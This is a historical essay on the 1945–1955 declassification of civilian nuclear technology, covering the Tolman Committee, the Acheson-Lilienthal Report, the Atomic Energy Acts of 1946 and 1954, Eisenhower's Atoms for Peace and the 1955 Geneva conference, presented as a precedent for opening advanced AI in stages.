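# Atoms for Peace, the declassification of civilian nuclear technology in the 1950s, and what it suggests about opening AI in stages

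## Nuclear secrecy and the two routes to a bomb, 1945–1953

Atoms for Peace was an American program for sharing civilian nuclear technology with other countries. President Dwight Eisenhower announced it at the United Nations in December 1953. Over the following decade the United States, its allies and the Soviet Union published much of what they knew about reactors and supplied research reactors, fuel and training to dozens of states. They kept weapon designs and most uranium enrichment technology secret. Before the program, American law had treated nearly everything about atomic energy as secret from the moment somebody discovered it.

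Governments have rarely guarded a useful and dangerous technology as closely as nuclear technology and then released it in stages, starting with the less dangerous parts. The case has drawn new interest because some people now propose a similar approach for the most capable AI systems, with a period in which only a few organizations may develop them, followed by a staged opening. Whether the nuclear precedent should encourage or worry them depends on what the released parts made possible, which takes a little physics to explain.

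### Enrichment and plutonium

A nuclear bomb needs fissile material, whose atoms split when a neutron strikes them and release more neutrons. Those neutrons split more atoms, in a chain reaction fast enough to cause an explosion. The two most important kinds, according to the Union of Concerned Scientists' *Fissile Materials Basics*, are uranium-235 and plutonium-239. Getting enough of either is the hardest part of making a bomb.

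Uranium-235 makes up only about 0.7 per cent of natural uranium. Almost all the rest is uranium-238, which cannot sustain an explosive chain reaction. Enrichment means raising the share of uranium-235. The two isotopes (variants of one element that differ only in weight) behave almost identically in chemical reactions, so a plant has to separate them by their tiny difference in weight, repeating the process many times. In the 1940s and 1950s this required huge industrial plants. When the United States planned a new enrichment plant in Kentucky in 1950, five utilities proposed a large new power station that would supply only half of the plant's electricity, according to the *Ninth Semiannual Report of the Atomic Energy Commission* (1951).

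Most power reactors today use uranium enriched to between 3 and 5 per cent. Weapons use about 90 per cent, and anything from 20 per cent up counts as highly enriched uranium, or HEU. Most of the work of enriching uranium to weapons grade goes into reaching reactor grade, as the Nuclear Threat Initiative's tutorial *Nuclear 101* points out, so a country that can make its own power-station fuel has done most of the work of making bomb material. A rough count of atoms shows why. Of 1,000 atoms of natural uranium, about 7 are uranium-235. To reach 4 per cent, a plant has to remove about 825 of the other 993. To go from there to 90 per cent, it has to remove only about 167 more.

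Plutonium-239 does not, for practical purposes, occur in nature. Reactors make it when some of the uranium-238 in their fuel absorbs neutrons and turns into plutonium. The used fuel is an intensely radioactive mixture of uranium, plutonium and waste. Reprocessing chemically separates the plutonium and the leftover uranium from that mixture. Because plutonium and uranium are different elements, they can be separated chemically, so this route requires a reactor and a reprocessing plant instead of an enrichment plant.

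How much plutonium a reactor makes depends mainly on its power. As a rule of thumb, it makes about a gram a day for each megawatt of heat. A 100-kilowatt teaching reactor running continuously would make less than 40 grams a year, and a bomb takes kilograms. A 40-megawatt reactor would make up to about 15 kilograms a year. Much of the later argument over which reactors were safe to share depended on this calculation.

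Most reactors need a moderator, a material that slows neutrons so that they split uranium-235 more readily, and the choice of moderator affects whether the fuel must be enriched. HyperPhysics' *Light Water Reactors* explains that ordinary water absorbs so many neutrons that the reactor needs somewhat enriched fuel to run. Heavy water, made with the heavier form of hydrogen called deuterium, absorbs far fewer, so a reactor that uses it can run on natural uranium, as can one that uses very pure graphite. A country with uranium ore and heavy water can therefore skip enrichment, and the fuel it loads is more than 99 per cent uranium-238, the raw material of plutonium. Operators of the later Canadian heavy-water power reactors, known as CANDU, can also change fuel while the reactor runs. Fuel removed early contains plutonium better suited to weapons, which is why *CANDU Reactors*, on the French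 physicists' site La Radioactivité, warns that the design may favor proliferation, the spread of nuclear weapons to further states. Heavy-water reactors also have civilian uses, producing electricity and isotopes for hospitals, and their plutonium stays in the used fuel unless reprocessing separates it.

Civilian and military programs thus share most of their steps. Both mine and refine uranium, both may enrich it, though to different levels, and both run reactors. Civilian programs may also reprocess fuel, as military ones do, but to burn the plutonium for power. Only shaping the material into a weapon is exclusively military. Even a research reactor, which produces neutrons for experiments, isotopes and training, carries a weapons risk. Its fresh fuel is potential bomb material if it runs on HEU, and it makes more plutonium if it runs on natural uranium. The Center for Arms Control and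 Non-Proliferation calls this a "see-sawing" threat.

### The scientists' secrecy and the army's

Physicists, not the military, began nuclear secrecy. *Classification Under the Atomic Energy Act*, a chapter of Arvin Quist's history of American classification, traces it to the Hungarian émigré Leo Szilard, who from February 1939 urged colleagues in America, Britain and France to withhold papers on fission for fear of a German bomb. The French group did not agree, and this first attempt failed. By the middle of 1940, before the United States entered the war, American journals were sending papers on fission to a committee of scientists for review.

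The episode is probably the best evidence that secrecy about basic science can work. One paper the Americans withheld contained a measurement showing that graphite would make an excellent moderator. German scientists made similar measurements, got them wrong, dropped graphite and turned to heavy water, of which they never had enough. Quist says only that the German program "might have been significantly different" had its scientists read the American result. Other examples from the same history point the other way. A Berkeley group published its discovery of neptunium, which held a clue to plutonium, and the British embassy protested. A Soviet physicist noticed that nuclear research had disappeared from American journals and correctly concluded that the Americans were working on a bomb.

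From 1942 the US Army ran the bomb program as the Manhattan Project, with British scientists working inside it and Canada taking part. This was the exclusive phase, when the three governments kept everyone else out. Using the bomb revealed the largest secret, that one could be built. Days after Hiroshima the American government published a general account of the project by the physicist Henry Smyth. Quist's *Declassification of Atomic-Energy Information* reproduces the rules that Smyth drew up for it with Richard Tolman, a scientific adviser to the project's head, General Leslie Groves. One test was whether fifteen competent people, no more than five of them senior, could discover the information for themselves within a year in a well-equipped college laboratory. The rules excluded anything on the construction of a bomb.

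### The Tolman Committee

In November 1945 Groves asked Tolman for a policy on everything else. Tolman assembled a committee of seven scientists, including Robert Oppenheimer, the wartime director of the Los Alamos weapons laboratory. The committee delivered its first report within the month.

The committee listed eight considerations in favor of releasing a piece of information. Six were that release might advance general science, general technology, or nuclear science or technology, whether military or non-military. The other two were that people outside the project already substantially knew the information, or could readily get it by theory or a minor experiment. The three considerations against release were damage to military security, to the American position in international discussions, and to the government's patents. The committee also considered counting "information that cannot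 be kept secret" as a reason for release but decided against it. That seems slightly inconsistent with the eighth consideration, which favored releasing information that outsiders could readily work out for themselves.

The committee's members did not believe that concealing scientific information could "in any long term contribute to the national security of the United States." They granted that close control might make sense if war was likely within five or ten years, but thought that the same control "would weaken us disastrously for the future", perhaps twenty years on. The argument is that secrecy delays a rival only until the rival learns the information, but hampers the country's own scientists for as long as it lasts. One can discount this somewhat, since the members were scientists who wanted to publish. They sorted topics into those to release at once, those to consider later and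 those to keep secret, and they advised against showing reviewers the whole list because it would reveal the shape of the project.

President Truman approved the policy, and the first declassification guide followed in March 1946. In August the senior reviewers went further than Tolman had, telling Groves that the facts of nature "cannot long be kept as classified information" and that trying to keep them secret for even a year or two did the country no good. Reviewers had cleared about 500 documents by the end of the year.

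### The Atomic Energy Act of 1946

Three weeks before that letter, Congress had taken the opposite approach. The *Atomic Energy Act of 1946* put the whole field under a new civilian Atomic Energy Commission, which would own all fissile material in the country and every plant able to make it in bomb quantities. The act also made it a crime to export such material or help produce it abroad.

The Act also created Restricted Data, a legal category covering "all data" on making or using atomic weapons, producing fissile material, and using that material to generate power. The definition applied regardless of who produced the information or where it came from. A fact about reactors was therefore restricted from the moment of discovery, without any official having to classify it, and stayed restricted until the Commission decided that publishing it would not adversely affect "the common defense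 and security". This standard was hard to meet, since almost any technical fact might help an adversary a little. A jury could recommend death for anyone convicted of passing Restricted Data to another country with intent to injure the United States.

The law put power generation in the same category as bombs. It also barred the exchange of information with other nations on industrial uses of atomic energy until Congress declared by joint resolution that "effective and enforceable international safeguards" existed. (In this report, safeguards are the accounts, inspections and other checks that should reveal any diversion of civilian material.) The clause made no exception for Britain and Canada, the wartime partners. Officials of the three countries still met about once a year to keep their declassification rules in step, and the Commission started a technical exchange with the British, but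 it did not tell the responsible committee of Congress about the exchange until the summer of 1948. In February 1950, the Commission learned that Klaus Fuchs, a British physicist who had worked on the Manhattan Project, had been spying for the Soviet Union, the country the law was chiefly meant to keep from getting atomic secrets. The exchange with the British then shrank sharply.

### "Safe" and "dangerous"

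When Congress passed the Act, a plan for international safeguards was already before the United Nations. A committee under Dean Acheson, the under secretary of state, had written it with a board of five consultants under David Lilienthal, head of the Tennessee Valley Authority. Oppenheimer was the board's physicist. The State Department published the plan in 1946 as *Report on the International Control of Atomic Energy*, usually called the Acheson-Lilienthal Report.

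The consultants started from the overlap described above. Because peaceful development and bomb development were "in much of their course interchangeable and interdependent", a promise to do only the peaceful kind rested on good faith alone. After studying inspection closely, they concluded unanimously that it would not be enough on its own. A single enrichment plant would need some 300 inspectors. Inspectors would not recognize a process they had never heard of, and able people would not want the job because it offered a motive "pathetically inadequate to their immense and dreary task." Worst of all, each country's suspicion of the others would itself be a reason to start a secret program.

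*The Acheson-Lilienthal Report* proposed taking the dangerous work away from nations, giving it to an international authority, and leaving the rest open. An activity counted as dangerous if it went a good way toward solving one of the three problems of making a bomb: getting the raw material, producing fissile material, or turning it into a weapon. The report therefore classed uranium mining, enrichment, plutonium-making reactors, reprocessing and weapons research as dangerous. An activity counted as safe if it was physically incapable of contributing to a bomb, even with little supervision and whatever its operators intended. Radioactive tracers for medicine and science and small research reactors qualified easily. Power reactors were a more doubtful case and qualified only if they ran on "denatured" fuel, which is fissile material mixed with something that makes it unsuitable for explosives,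 and contained no extra uranium from which to breed plutonium.

By this test a natural-uranium reactor of any real power was dangerous, since its fuel is almost all uranium-238. The consultants acknowledged that the safe plants in their scheme depended on the dangerous ones for fuel. Denaturing was the weakest part of the scheme. Technical advances might undo it, as the consultants accepted, and a group of experts soon had to publish a clarification because the public had misunderstood how much safety it offered. The consultants wrote that the line between safe and dangerous "will not stay fixed", and that an agency deserved confidence only if it could keep redrawing that line.

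Truman chose Bernard Baruch, a 75-year-old financier, to present the plan to the United Nations in June 1946. Baruch kept most of it but added punishments for violators that no country could veto in the Security Council. Under his plan, the United States would give up its bombs only in stages, as international control took hold. Five days later the Soviet delegate, Andrei Gromyko, proposed a treaty that would ban atomic weapons first and add enforcement measures afterwards. Each side's preferred order left the other exposed in the meantime, and the U.S. Department of Energy's *Negotiating International Control* says neither showed any willingness to compromise. At the end of December, ten of the twelve members of the UN commission voted for Baruch's plan and the Soviet Union and Poland abstained, but the Soviet veto in the Security Council prevented its adoption.

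Better terms might not have saved the Baruch Plan. Stalin had begun a crash program to build a bomb in August 1945, before the plan was proposed, and the Wilson Center's *The Soviet Union and the Baruch Plan* quotes Gromyko, forty years later, as certain that Stalin would never have given up his own bomb. Cables between Stalin and his foreign minister show them working to make the Soviet position look reasonable, but that is not evidence that they wanted an agreement. The safeguards required by the 1946 Act never arrived, so its bar on industrial exchange stayed in place.

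### What was no longer exclusive

The Soviet Union tested its first bomb in August 1949, four years after Hiroshima. Britain, largely cut off from American help, tested one in October 1952. Other countries made more modest progress. France had a low-power heavy-water reactor running by the end of 1948. Norway produced heavy water, and the Netherlands had hidden ten tons of uranium oxide through the war. They used these materials in a joint reactor, which they started in July 1951.

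The Tolman guide had allowed the release of some information on experimental reactors below 100 kilowatts as early as 1946, but most reactor design stayed secret until after the Soviet test. In February 1950 American, British and Canadian officials agreed to declassify all information on low-power research reactors, partly because the French and Norwegian reactors had made the secrecy awkward. The public announcement came that November. According to the U.S. Department of Energy's *Restricted Data Declassification Decisions, 1946 to the Present* (2001), the release covered "all information necessary for the design, construction and operation" of a set of named reactors, including two that used natural uranium and heavy water, CP-3 near Chicago and ZEEP in Canada. Information on larger research reactors with features useful for making plutonium or power, such as Canada's heavy-water NRX, was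 released only in part, and plutonium-production reactors remained secret.

The U.S. Atomic Energy Commission justified the release by saying that low-power research reactors "cannot produce atomic weapons or power." It was right about the quantities such reactors could produce. But students in any country could now read the designs and learn how to work with natural uranium and heavy water, a skill that also applies to larger reactors. The Commission wanted this to happen in the United States, where it hoped to speed the training of reactor engineers. It opened a reactor school at Oak Ridge and promised to lend North Carolina's state university up to a kilogram of uranium-235 for a five-kilowatt reactor on campus, with guards for the fuel.

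The three governments revised their guide again in April 1952, and in 1953 they released data that engineers needed to judge whether power reactors were feasible. Congress had also loosened the law slightly in October 1951, when *Public Law 235* (1951) let the Commission share certain Restricted Data with other nations under conditions. In August 1953 Norway hosted an open conference on heavy-water reactors. Eighteen countries, including India and Israel, sent people, and the Americans declassified some material for it.

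So the large opening, which required a new Atomic Energy Act in 1954, began after the monopoly had ended. Three countries had exploded nuclear weapons, and anyone with access to a technical library could learn how to build a small heavy-water reactor. Most countries still lacked enriched uranium, powerful reactors, and people who had run them.

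## Eisenhower's proposal and the 1954 Atomic Energy Act

On 8 December 1953 Eisenhower proposed to the UN General Assembly that "the governments principally involved", including the Soviet Union, give natural uranium and fissile material from their stockpiles to a new international atomic energy agency. The first contributions would be small. The agency would store and guard the material and supply it to countries that lacked uranium, for peaceful work in medicine, agriculture and, in particular, electricity for "the power-starved areas of the world."

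Much of *Eisenhower's "Atoms for Peace" Speech* (1953) concerned weapons. Eisenhower told the delegates that the American stockpile had many times the explosive power of all the bombs and shells of the Second World War. The American monopoly had ended several years earlier, and he expected the knowledge to spread in time to other countries, "possibly all others." He then set out four aims for his plan: to encourage worldwide research on peaceful uses, begin to reduce the destructive power of the world's stockpiles, show people that the great powers cared about more than armaments, and open a new channel for talks.

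Eisenhower presented the lack of worldwide inspection as a merit of his proposal, because the dispute over inspection and control had helped defeat the Baruch Plan. His speech also set no conditions for the countries that would receive the material, although *Atoms for Peace* (2014), an article in the magazine Distillations, describes a bargain in which countries gave up atomic weapons in return for the technology. In 1954 the United States added a narrower condition, that recipients not use what it supplied for weapons.

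### From Operation Candor to the pool

The speech began as a much gloomier series about the nuclear arms race. In January 1953 a panel of State Department consultants under Oppenheimer advised the incoming administration to tell the public more about the arms race, and Eisenhower's staff planned the series to do so, calling it Operation Candor. C. D. Jackson, a magazine publisher turned presidential adviser on psychological warfare, ran it with help from Lewis Strauss, the new chairman of the Atomic Energy Commission. The Eisenhower Library lists a 22 July memorandum on Candor among the drafting papers. Jackson and others found the drafts too grim, and Eisenhower never delivered them. In August the Soviet Union tested a bomb about twenty times as powerful as its first.

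The idea of a pool of fissile material dates from about August or September 1953. The Eisenhower Foundation's *C. D. Jackson Explains the Origins and Development* summarizes a letter of February 1955 in which Jackson credited the idea to Eisenhower, in a memorandum to Strauss in August 1953. The surviving papers suggest a slightly later date for the written version. The State Department's *Policy of the United States With Respect to Atomic Energy*, a list of diplomatic documents, places a memorandum to Strauss from Robert Cutler, the president's national security assistant, between papers of 9 and 14 September. Strauss answered on 17 September. Either Jackson misdated the memorandum by a few weeks or Eisenhower had first raised the idea informally.

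Eisenhower wanted to know whether the agency could make its material safe from theft or seizure. Strauss suggested diluting it in so much liquid that a thief would need a supertanker's load to make one bomb. In early December Eisenhower showed the draft to the British and French leaders in Bermuda. Churchill used the meeting to press for a return to close nuclear cooperation, according to the Eisenhower Foundation's *Eisenhower and Churchill Discuss Atomic Weapons, Nuclear Cooperation*. Eisenhower spoke in New York three days later.

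### Motives

Historians disagree about what the plan was for, partly because the people who worked on it wanted different things. Concern about how many bombs the Soviet Union could build best explains the pool itself. *Eisenhower's Atoms for Peace Program* (2021), a set of lecture notes from NuclearPolicy101, traces this concern to NSC 68, an American strategy paper of 1950. Its drafters feared a single Soviet strike on the hundred largest American cities. They assumed that half the bombs would reach their targets, so the Soviet Union would need 200, which they expected it to have by mid-1954. Oppenheimer's panel later estimated that it would take between 600 and 15,000 bombs to ruin the American economy. On either estimate, the danger grew with the Soviet stock of fissile material.

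Equal contributions would take a larger share of the smaller stockpile. Suppose the United States had material for 1,000 bombs and the Soviet Union for 100. If each gave up enough for 50, the Americans would lose a twentieth of their stock and the Soviets half. Eisenhower's aides understood this. The historian John Krige, in *Atoms for Peace, Scientific Internationalism and Scientific Intelligence*, quotes their suggestion that the American share be a quantity "X" that the United States could spare but that would be "difficult for the Soviets to match." State Department officials discussing an outline of the agency early in 1954 confirmed that the Soviet contribution would have to equal the American one in value, though it could consist of different materials.

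The proposal was weak as arms control from the start. Small contributions would barely slow a growing Soviet program, and Strauss had warned Eisenhower that hydrogen bombs would invalidate the calculation, because they need much less fissile material for a given explosive power. Secretary of State John Foster Dulles described the plan differently to different audiences. In September 1954 he assured the United Nations that its initial provisions would not affect Soviet military capability. In 1956 he told Congress that its main attraction was to keep the Soviet Union from building a stockpile large enough for "a completely devastating attack". The two statements are consistent only if he expected the contributions to grow enormously.

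Krige puts more weight on propaganda. On 30 October 1953, five weeks before the speech, Eisenhower had approved a strategy that treated nuclear weapons like any other munitions, and during his presidency the American stockpile grew from about 1,000 weapons to more than 20,000. A government arming at that rate had reason to want a peaceful nuclear program to show the world. The Soviets would look bad if they refused to join and would lose nuclear material if they accepted. The State Department's *History of IAEA Negotiations*, a confidential internal account from 1956, supports Krige. The first benefit it lists is that the proposal helped counter the Soviet campaign for a ban on nuclear weapons.

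Part of Krige's argument fails, however, because he gets the dates wrong. He presents Atoms for Peace as the answer to an outcry over the Bravo test, a hydrogen bomb explosion in the Pacific that scattered fallout on islanders and on the crew of a Japanese fishing boat. He dates the test to 1 March 1953 and quotes Eisenhower worrying, at a National Security Council meeting on 6 May 1953, that the world would think Americans "skunks, saber-rattlers and warmongers". Bravo took place on 1 March 1954, almost three months after the Atoms for Peace speech, so it cannot have prompted the speech. A remark about Bravo must come from the Council's meeting on 6 May 1954. The Council had also met on 6 May 1953, which probably explains the slip.

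The rest of the propaganda argument still holds because it relies on documents from before December 1953. The Bravo test may also help explain why the administration promoted the peaceful atom so hard from the spring of 1954.

Peter Lavoy's *The Enduring Effects of Atoms for Peace*, published by the Arms Control Association, stresses competition with the Soviet Union. Soviet engineers would soon be able to offer reactors to other countries, and American officials feared a Soviet triumph in the developing world if the United States still refused to export anything. If the Soviet Union was going to supply reactors anyway, continued American secrecy would have done less to limit the spread of nuclear technology than it seems. But it is hard to know how much the Soviets would have offered without an American program to compete with.

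The government also wanted to build a nuclear industry at home. Soon after the 1952 election, Charles Thomas, the president of the chemical company Monsanto, suggested to Eisenhower that private firms take a larger part in nuclear power. Most firms were reluctant because the engineering was difficult and the economics looked dismal. Krige describes how the Commission used rivalry with other countries to win them over. In October 1953, one of its members announced that the government would build a full-scale demonstration power station at Shippingport, Pennsylvania. Three weeks before the speech, the Commission sent the Bureau of the Budget two draft bills, one to let private industry develop reactors and the other to loosen the rules on information. So the change in the law was already under way for domestic reasons when Eisenhower spoke.

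Finally, Eisenhower seems to have hoped for a real opening to Moscow. Stalin had died in March and the fighting in Korea had stopped in July. One person interviewed by the Boston broadcaster WGBH thought Eisenhower knew complete disarmament was impractical and wanted a first step that both sides could accept without agreeing on inspection. That aim is compatible with the wish to shrink the Soviet stockpile. Eisenhower and his staff called the plan "Baruch by the backdoor".

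The planners worried mainly about a larger Soviet arsenal, and stopping other countries from building bombs was not a leading motive in any of these accounts. The lecture notes plausibly give this as the reason the planners thought so little about plutonium from the reactors they meant to encourage.

### Molotov's warning

The Soviet government raised that problem within five months. From January 1954 Dulles and the Soviet foreign minister, Vyacheslav Molotov, exchanged notes, at first largely about procedure and a Soviet demand that all nuclear powers renounce the use of the weapons. On 19 March Dulles sent an outline of the proposed agency. Molotov handed him the reply in Geneva on 27 April. (The lecture notes place the exchange in Moscow in March, but the State Department history is closer to the diplomatic record and more likely to be right.)

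In his note, Molotov mostly repeated the demand for a ban, but he also made two technical objections. The first was that small contributions to an agency would not reduce the material going into weapons. The second was that power stations make weapons material as a by-product, so spreading them would increase the world's supply "without any limitations."

Molotov was right about the physics, although the Soviets were using the point to bargain for their ban. A reactor makes about a gram of plutonium a day for each megawatt of heat, so a power reactor producing 300 megawatts of heat could make up to about 110 kilograms in a year of continuous running. In July 1955 the Soviet government offered the agency 50 kilograms of fissile material. A single power station of modest size could therefore produce more weapons material in its used fuel each year than the Soviet Union had offered to contribute.

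Dulles gave Molotov an informal answer on 1 May, and a formal one followed on 9 July. The Americans said the plan had never been meant to control weapons, although Eisenhower had listed shrinking the stockpiles among its aims. On plutonium, they replied that "ways could be devised" to guard against diversion from power reactors, and that some peaceful uses involved no weapons-grade material at all. They added that countries with the knowledge had a duty to share it, and that the United States felt free to go ahead without the Soviet Union.

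The second half of the answer was sound, since isotopes for hospitals do not help anyone build a bomb. The first half was a promise to solve the problem later. That promise also fit poorly with Eisenhower's speech, in which he had recommended the plan partly because it could start without a worldwide inspection system. The officials who discussed the outline early in 1954 had already accepted that the agency would need the right to inspect the material it supplied.

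Robert Bowie, the State Department's head of policy planning, led a study of the problem. According to the lecture notes, the study recommended that the new agency run multinational fuel centers so that developing countries would not need to enrich uranium or separate plutonium themselves. This addressed the core of Molotov's objection, because the plutonium would stay in the used fuel. But the agency did not yet exist, and only a few countries knew how to do the work.

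Dulles, meanwhile, wanted to keep the plan alive in public. The State Department recorded that on the eve of his May meeting with Molotov, he told the British foreign secretary he would rather not issue a joint statement showing that the president's plan had been rejected. By August he was telling reporters that the latest Soviet note was 99 per cent negative, according to a newspaper item headed *Report On Talks With Soviet*.

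The Soviets then softened their position, offering in September to examine the American ideas on diversion. In November the Americans proposed a joint study by experts. The Soviet government accepted and dropped its insistence that a ban come first, but complained that it was raising the link between peaceful uses and weapons for the third time. Experts from six countries met in Geneva in late August 1955, almost sixteen months after Dulles's first reply. Their ideas, described in the *Report for Atomic Energy Commission* on the talks, included limiting the enrichment of most power-reactor fuel to 5 per cent and using radioactive tracers to help inspectors follow sensitive material. Isidor Rabi, the physicist who led the American delegation, found the Soviets willing to admit that inspection might work but unenthusiastic about it.

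Rabi himself was worried. The next month, a year after the 1954 Atomic Energy Act became law, he told a State Department adviser that without effective international controls "even a country like India" would start making nuclear weapons once it had some plutonium.

### What the 1954 Act changed

Eisenhower signed the Atomic Energy Act of 1954 on 30 August. The Atomic Energy Commission called it the most significant event for its program in the second half of that year. The Act's opening declaration committed atomic energy to both world peace and "free competition in private enterprise".

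At home, the Act ended the government's monopoly on reactors. A company could now own and operate one under a license from the Commission, though the government owned the fissile material inside it until 1964. Companies could also apply for access to secret reactor information if their staff obtained security clearances, so American industry was the first to benefit from the opening.

For exports, Congress replaced the old bar on industrial exchange with a procedure in section 123 of the Act. The United States would negotiate an agreement for cooperation with the other country, setting out what they would share and for how long. The other government had to guarantee to protect the information and material, pass nothing on without permission, and use none of it for weapons or any other military purpose (a peaceful-purposes clause). The president then had to find in writing that the agreement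 would promote American security and not pose an "unreasonable risk" to it. The text went to the congressional committee on atomic energy for thirty days, but Congress did not have to vote for it.

Once an agreement with a country was in force, the Commission could license exports to that country and share Restricted Data on reactors with it. The Act barred sharing any information on the design or manufacture of weapons under these civilian agreements. It allowed sharing data on producing fissile material, so whether enrichment stayed secret depended more on the Commission's choices than on the statute. Section 123 itself did not require inspections. Congress required a promise of peaceful use as the central condition of American supply, though the Acheson-Lilienthal consultants had thought such a promise too weak on its own. American officials would have to negotiate with each country for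 any right to check that it was keeping the promise.

Congress also changed the test for making information public. The 1946 Act had required that publication not adversely affect "the common defense and security". The 1954 Act let the Commission release whatever "can be published without undue risk" to defense and security. A report on reactor fuel, for example, might save American engineers years of work and a Soviet engineer a few weeks. Read strictly, the old test would have kept such a report secret, however large the benefit. The new test let the Commission weigh benefits against harm, as the Tolman Committee had in 1945, and accept a small risk for a large gain.

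The change was probably less abrupt than the wording suggests. The Commission had released the designs of low-power research reactors in 1950 under the stricter test, so it had never read that test quite literally. Declassification still sped up. By February 1956, according to Krige, reviewers had examined 25,000 technical reports. They made about a third of them public and moved about a quarter into a lower category open to engineers with a limited clearance, which presumably left some four in ten as secret as before. The Department of Energy's *Annual Report on the Restricted Data Program* (2001) also describes a shift in subject, from basic science until the mid-1950s to commercial applications in the late 1950s and 1960s.

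Under the 1954 Act, new findings about reactors or fissile material were still secret from the moment of discovery. Congress slightly widened the definition of Restricted Data by adding the design of weapons to their manufacture and use, but it made declassification easier. The Atomic Energy Commission could now release data if publication posed no "undue risk" to the common defense and security. The Act did not define "undue" and left that judgment to the Commission, which was also responsible for promoting nuclear power and so had its own reasons to find a risk acceptable.

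### From the pool to bilateral deals

The agreements for cooperation let the United States export without the international agency, which was taking shape slowly. In the summer of 1954, with the Soviets still demanding their ban, the Americans decided to draft the agency's charter without them. They consulted Britain and Canada first, then brought in France and four uranium producers: Belgium, South Africa, Australia and Portugal. The first draft they circulated made the agency more of a broker between suppliers and customers than a bank. A British draft also made it more of a clearing house for information. The March 1955 version allowed for both functions. By the time the Americans formally renewed the offer of joint contributions in April, they had another policy in place.

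In March 1955 Eisenhower directed the Commission to supply "free world" countries with limited amounts of uranium and fissile material, and to help them build power reactors. According to the Arms Control Association article, the aims were to maintain American leadership, reduce Soviet influence and secure foreign supplies of uranium and thorium. The United States could now choose its customers and set its own terms. It could also move quickly, since each agreement needed only one other government's consent.

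The plan lost much of its arms-control case when American sales to friendly countries replaced the pool. Under the pool, every kilogram that the United States gave for peaceful use was supposed to bring a Soviet kilogram out of the weapons stockpile. That exchange had made the idea attractive in 1953. The sales did not reduce the Soviet stockpile, but they still carried the risk Molotov had described, that reactors would make plutonium in more and more places.

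Soviet policy moved the same way for a time. In a note of July 1955, the Soviets proposed that supplying countries deliver material directly to the countries that asked for it, under agreements that the agency would sponsor. They also told Washington that they were already helping certain countries directly and meant to help more. In October they changed course and supported an agency that would have its own inspectors and take custody of material.

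## What was declassified for Geneva in 1955, and what stayed secret

A country that bought an American reactor also needed people who understood it, and they needed technical information to learn from. In 1954 the designs of the smallest research reactors were public, but most of what the United States knew about larger reactors and their fuel was still Restricted Data. Over the next six years the Atomic Energy Commission released nearly all the civilian part of it, most prominently at a United Nations conference in Geneva in August 1955. The release probably went further than the planners of 1953 had intended, because it came to include the chemistry for extracting plutonium from used fuel.

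### How a report became public

The Commission first decided which topics could be public and listed them in a guide. Reviewers then applied the guide to documents one at a time. The U.S. Department of Energy, which inherited the Commission's files, points out that the guide might achieve little without this review, since a document stayed secret as long as it contained any secret item. A report on civilian fuel might also reveal how much material a weapons plant produced. For that reason, according to the *Nineteenth Semiannual Report of the Atomic Energy Commission* (1956), the Commission could not release reports "on a block basis".

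Each report normally had three readers. An official at the laboratory or plant checked whether it was suitable for release. A "Responsible Reviewer", a leading scientist in the field, compared it with the guide. The Commission's declassification staff then made a final check. The Tolman Committee had designed essentially this procedure in 1945.

The guide also had to suit Britain and Canada. In October 1954, at the British laboratory at Harwell, the three countries agreed on much looser rules for reactors, and the Commission applied them from April 1955. The Commission said it had started revising the rules to help American industry, before anyone had proposed a conference. This is hard to accept in full, because by its own account Strauss had announced the president's plan for a conference in April 1954, six months before the Harwell meeting. The needs of industry and the Geneva conference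 probably both contributed to the looser rules.

American companies had access to a middle tier of information between secret and public. Quist describes a new "L" clearance, which required only a check of government records and gave access to Restricted Data marked Confidential, a grade below Secret. Reviewers could move a report from Secret to Confidential, and a company with a permit could then buy it from a sales office at Oak Ridge. The Commission also started a confidential monthly journal of abstracts for these companies. In July 1955 about 200 people from processing companies and utilities attended a closed meeting on reprocessing, where the Commission's staff described its plants and gave cost figures. The tier let American companies prepare to build a nuclear industry while foreign competitors waited, but it also gave many more people access to secrets after a lighter check.

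From April 1955 to February 1956, 35 scientists and engineers at Oak Ridge reviewed a backlog of 30,773 secret reports that looked useful to industry. (Histories often give the total as 25,000.) They released 10,916 in full (35 per cent), moved 8,574 (28 per cent) to the Confidential tier, and left the classification of the other 11,283 unchanged. Public demand also grew. The Commission's average daily sales of unclassified technical reports rose from 218 in September 1954 to 833 a year later.

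At full speed the team reviewed more than 2,000 reports a week, or about a dozen per reviewer per working day. That is fast for technical reports, but a later review at Los Alamos was much faster. In early 1973 about 25 people there reviewed 388,092 documents in 33 days, or about 470 per person per day. In 1978 a visitor found a report with significant weapon-design information in the open section of the laboratory's library. Government auditors concluded that 6 per cent of the documents declassified at Los Alamos in 1973 should have stayed secret. Quist mentions no comparable mistake in the 1955 review.

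### The conference

At the Bermuda meeting in December 1953, Strauss first suggested an international conference, which he thought might have propaganda value among scientists. According to Krige, the Americans at first planned a fairly small meeting in the United States. Rabi wanted a real exchange of scientific information, and his talks with the British physicist John Cockcroft made power reactors the main subject. In December 1954 the United Nations agreed to host the conference.

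The conference opened on 8 August 1955 and drew 1,428 delegates from 73 countries, some 900 journalists, and 1,067 papers. *The Geneva Conference*, a short history by the IAEA, the international agency Eisenhower had proposed, credits the papers to 38 governments. The Commission, writing within five months of the conference, counted only 23 countries and four UN agencies. The lower figure fits one organizer's recollection that 20 to 25 countries had real programs and the rest came to listen. The United States supplied 512 of the papers, almost half.

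The American papers covered uranium ores, nuclear measurements and reactor design, and Krige reports that they gave full engineering details of nuclear plants running or under construction. The Commission had also prepared an eight-volume reference set on research reactors, power reactors and isotopes. On 9 August Strauss presented the introductory volume to the conference's officers, including its president, Homi Bhabha, the physicist who ran India's atomic energy program. The Americans handed out 136 full sets in Geneva and put seven of the volumes on sale to the public. They also gave the UN library a collection of thousands of reports, like those they had already sent to 35 other countries and international organizations.

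The exhibit that visitors remembered was a small reactor, which the Oak Ridge laboratory had built, flown to Switzerland and installed in a pool of water on the conference grounds. Every fifteen minutes the operators switched off the pool lights and brought the reactor up to 100 kilowatts, so that visitors could see the blue glow its radiation produced in the water. About 63,000 people came, and qualified visitors could operate the reactor themselves, as Eisenhower had done in July. The company that ran Oak Ridge explained, in a document Krige quotes, that the exhibit should prove a reactor could run safely "without elaborate preparations or complicated facilities".

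A 100-kilowatt reactor makes too little plutonium to matter for weapons. Its fuel was 18 kilograms of uranium enriched to 20 per cent, which contained 3.6 kilograms of uranium-235 but would have needed further enrichment for a practical bomb. The exhibit was also a sales display. On the opening day the United States announced its prices for leasing enriched uranium and for selling natural uranium and heavy water. These prices had also been declassified, presumably because they could reveal something about production costs. At $25 per gram of uranium-235, the fuel in the pool was worth $90,000. Switzerland bought the reactor for $180,000.

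### What the official list records

The U.S. Department of Energy later compiled the Commission's decisions in one list, with the exceptions that applied at the time. The table gives the main decisions on reactors and materials after the 1950 release of small reactor designs.

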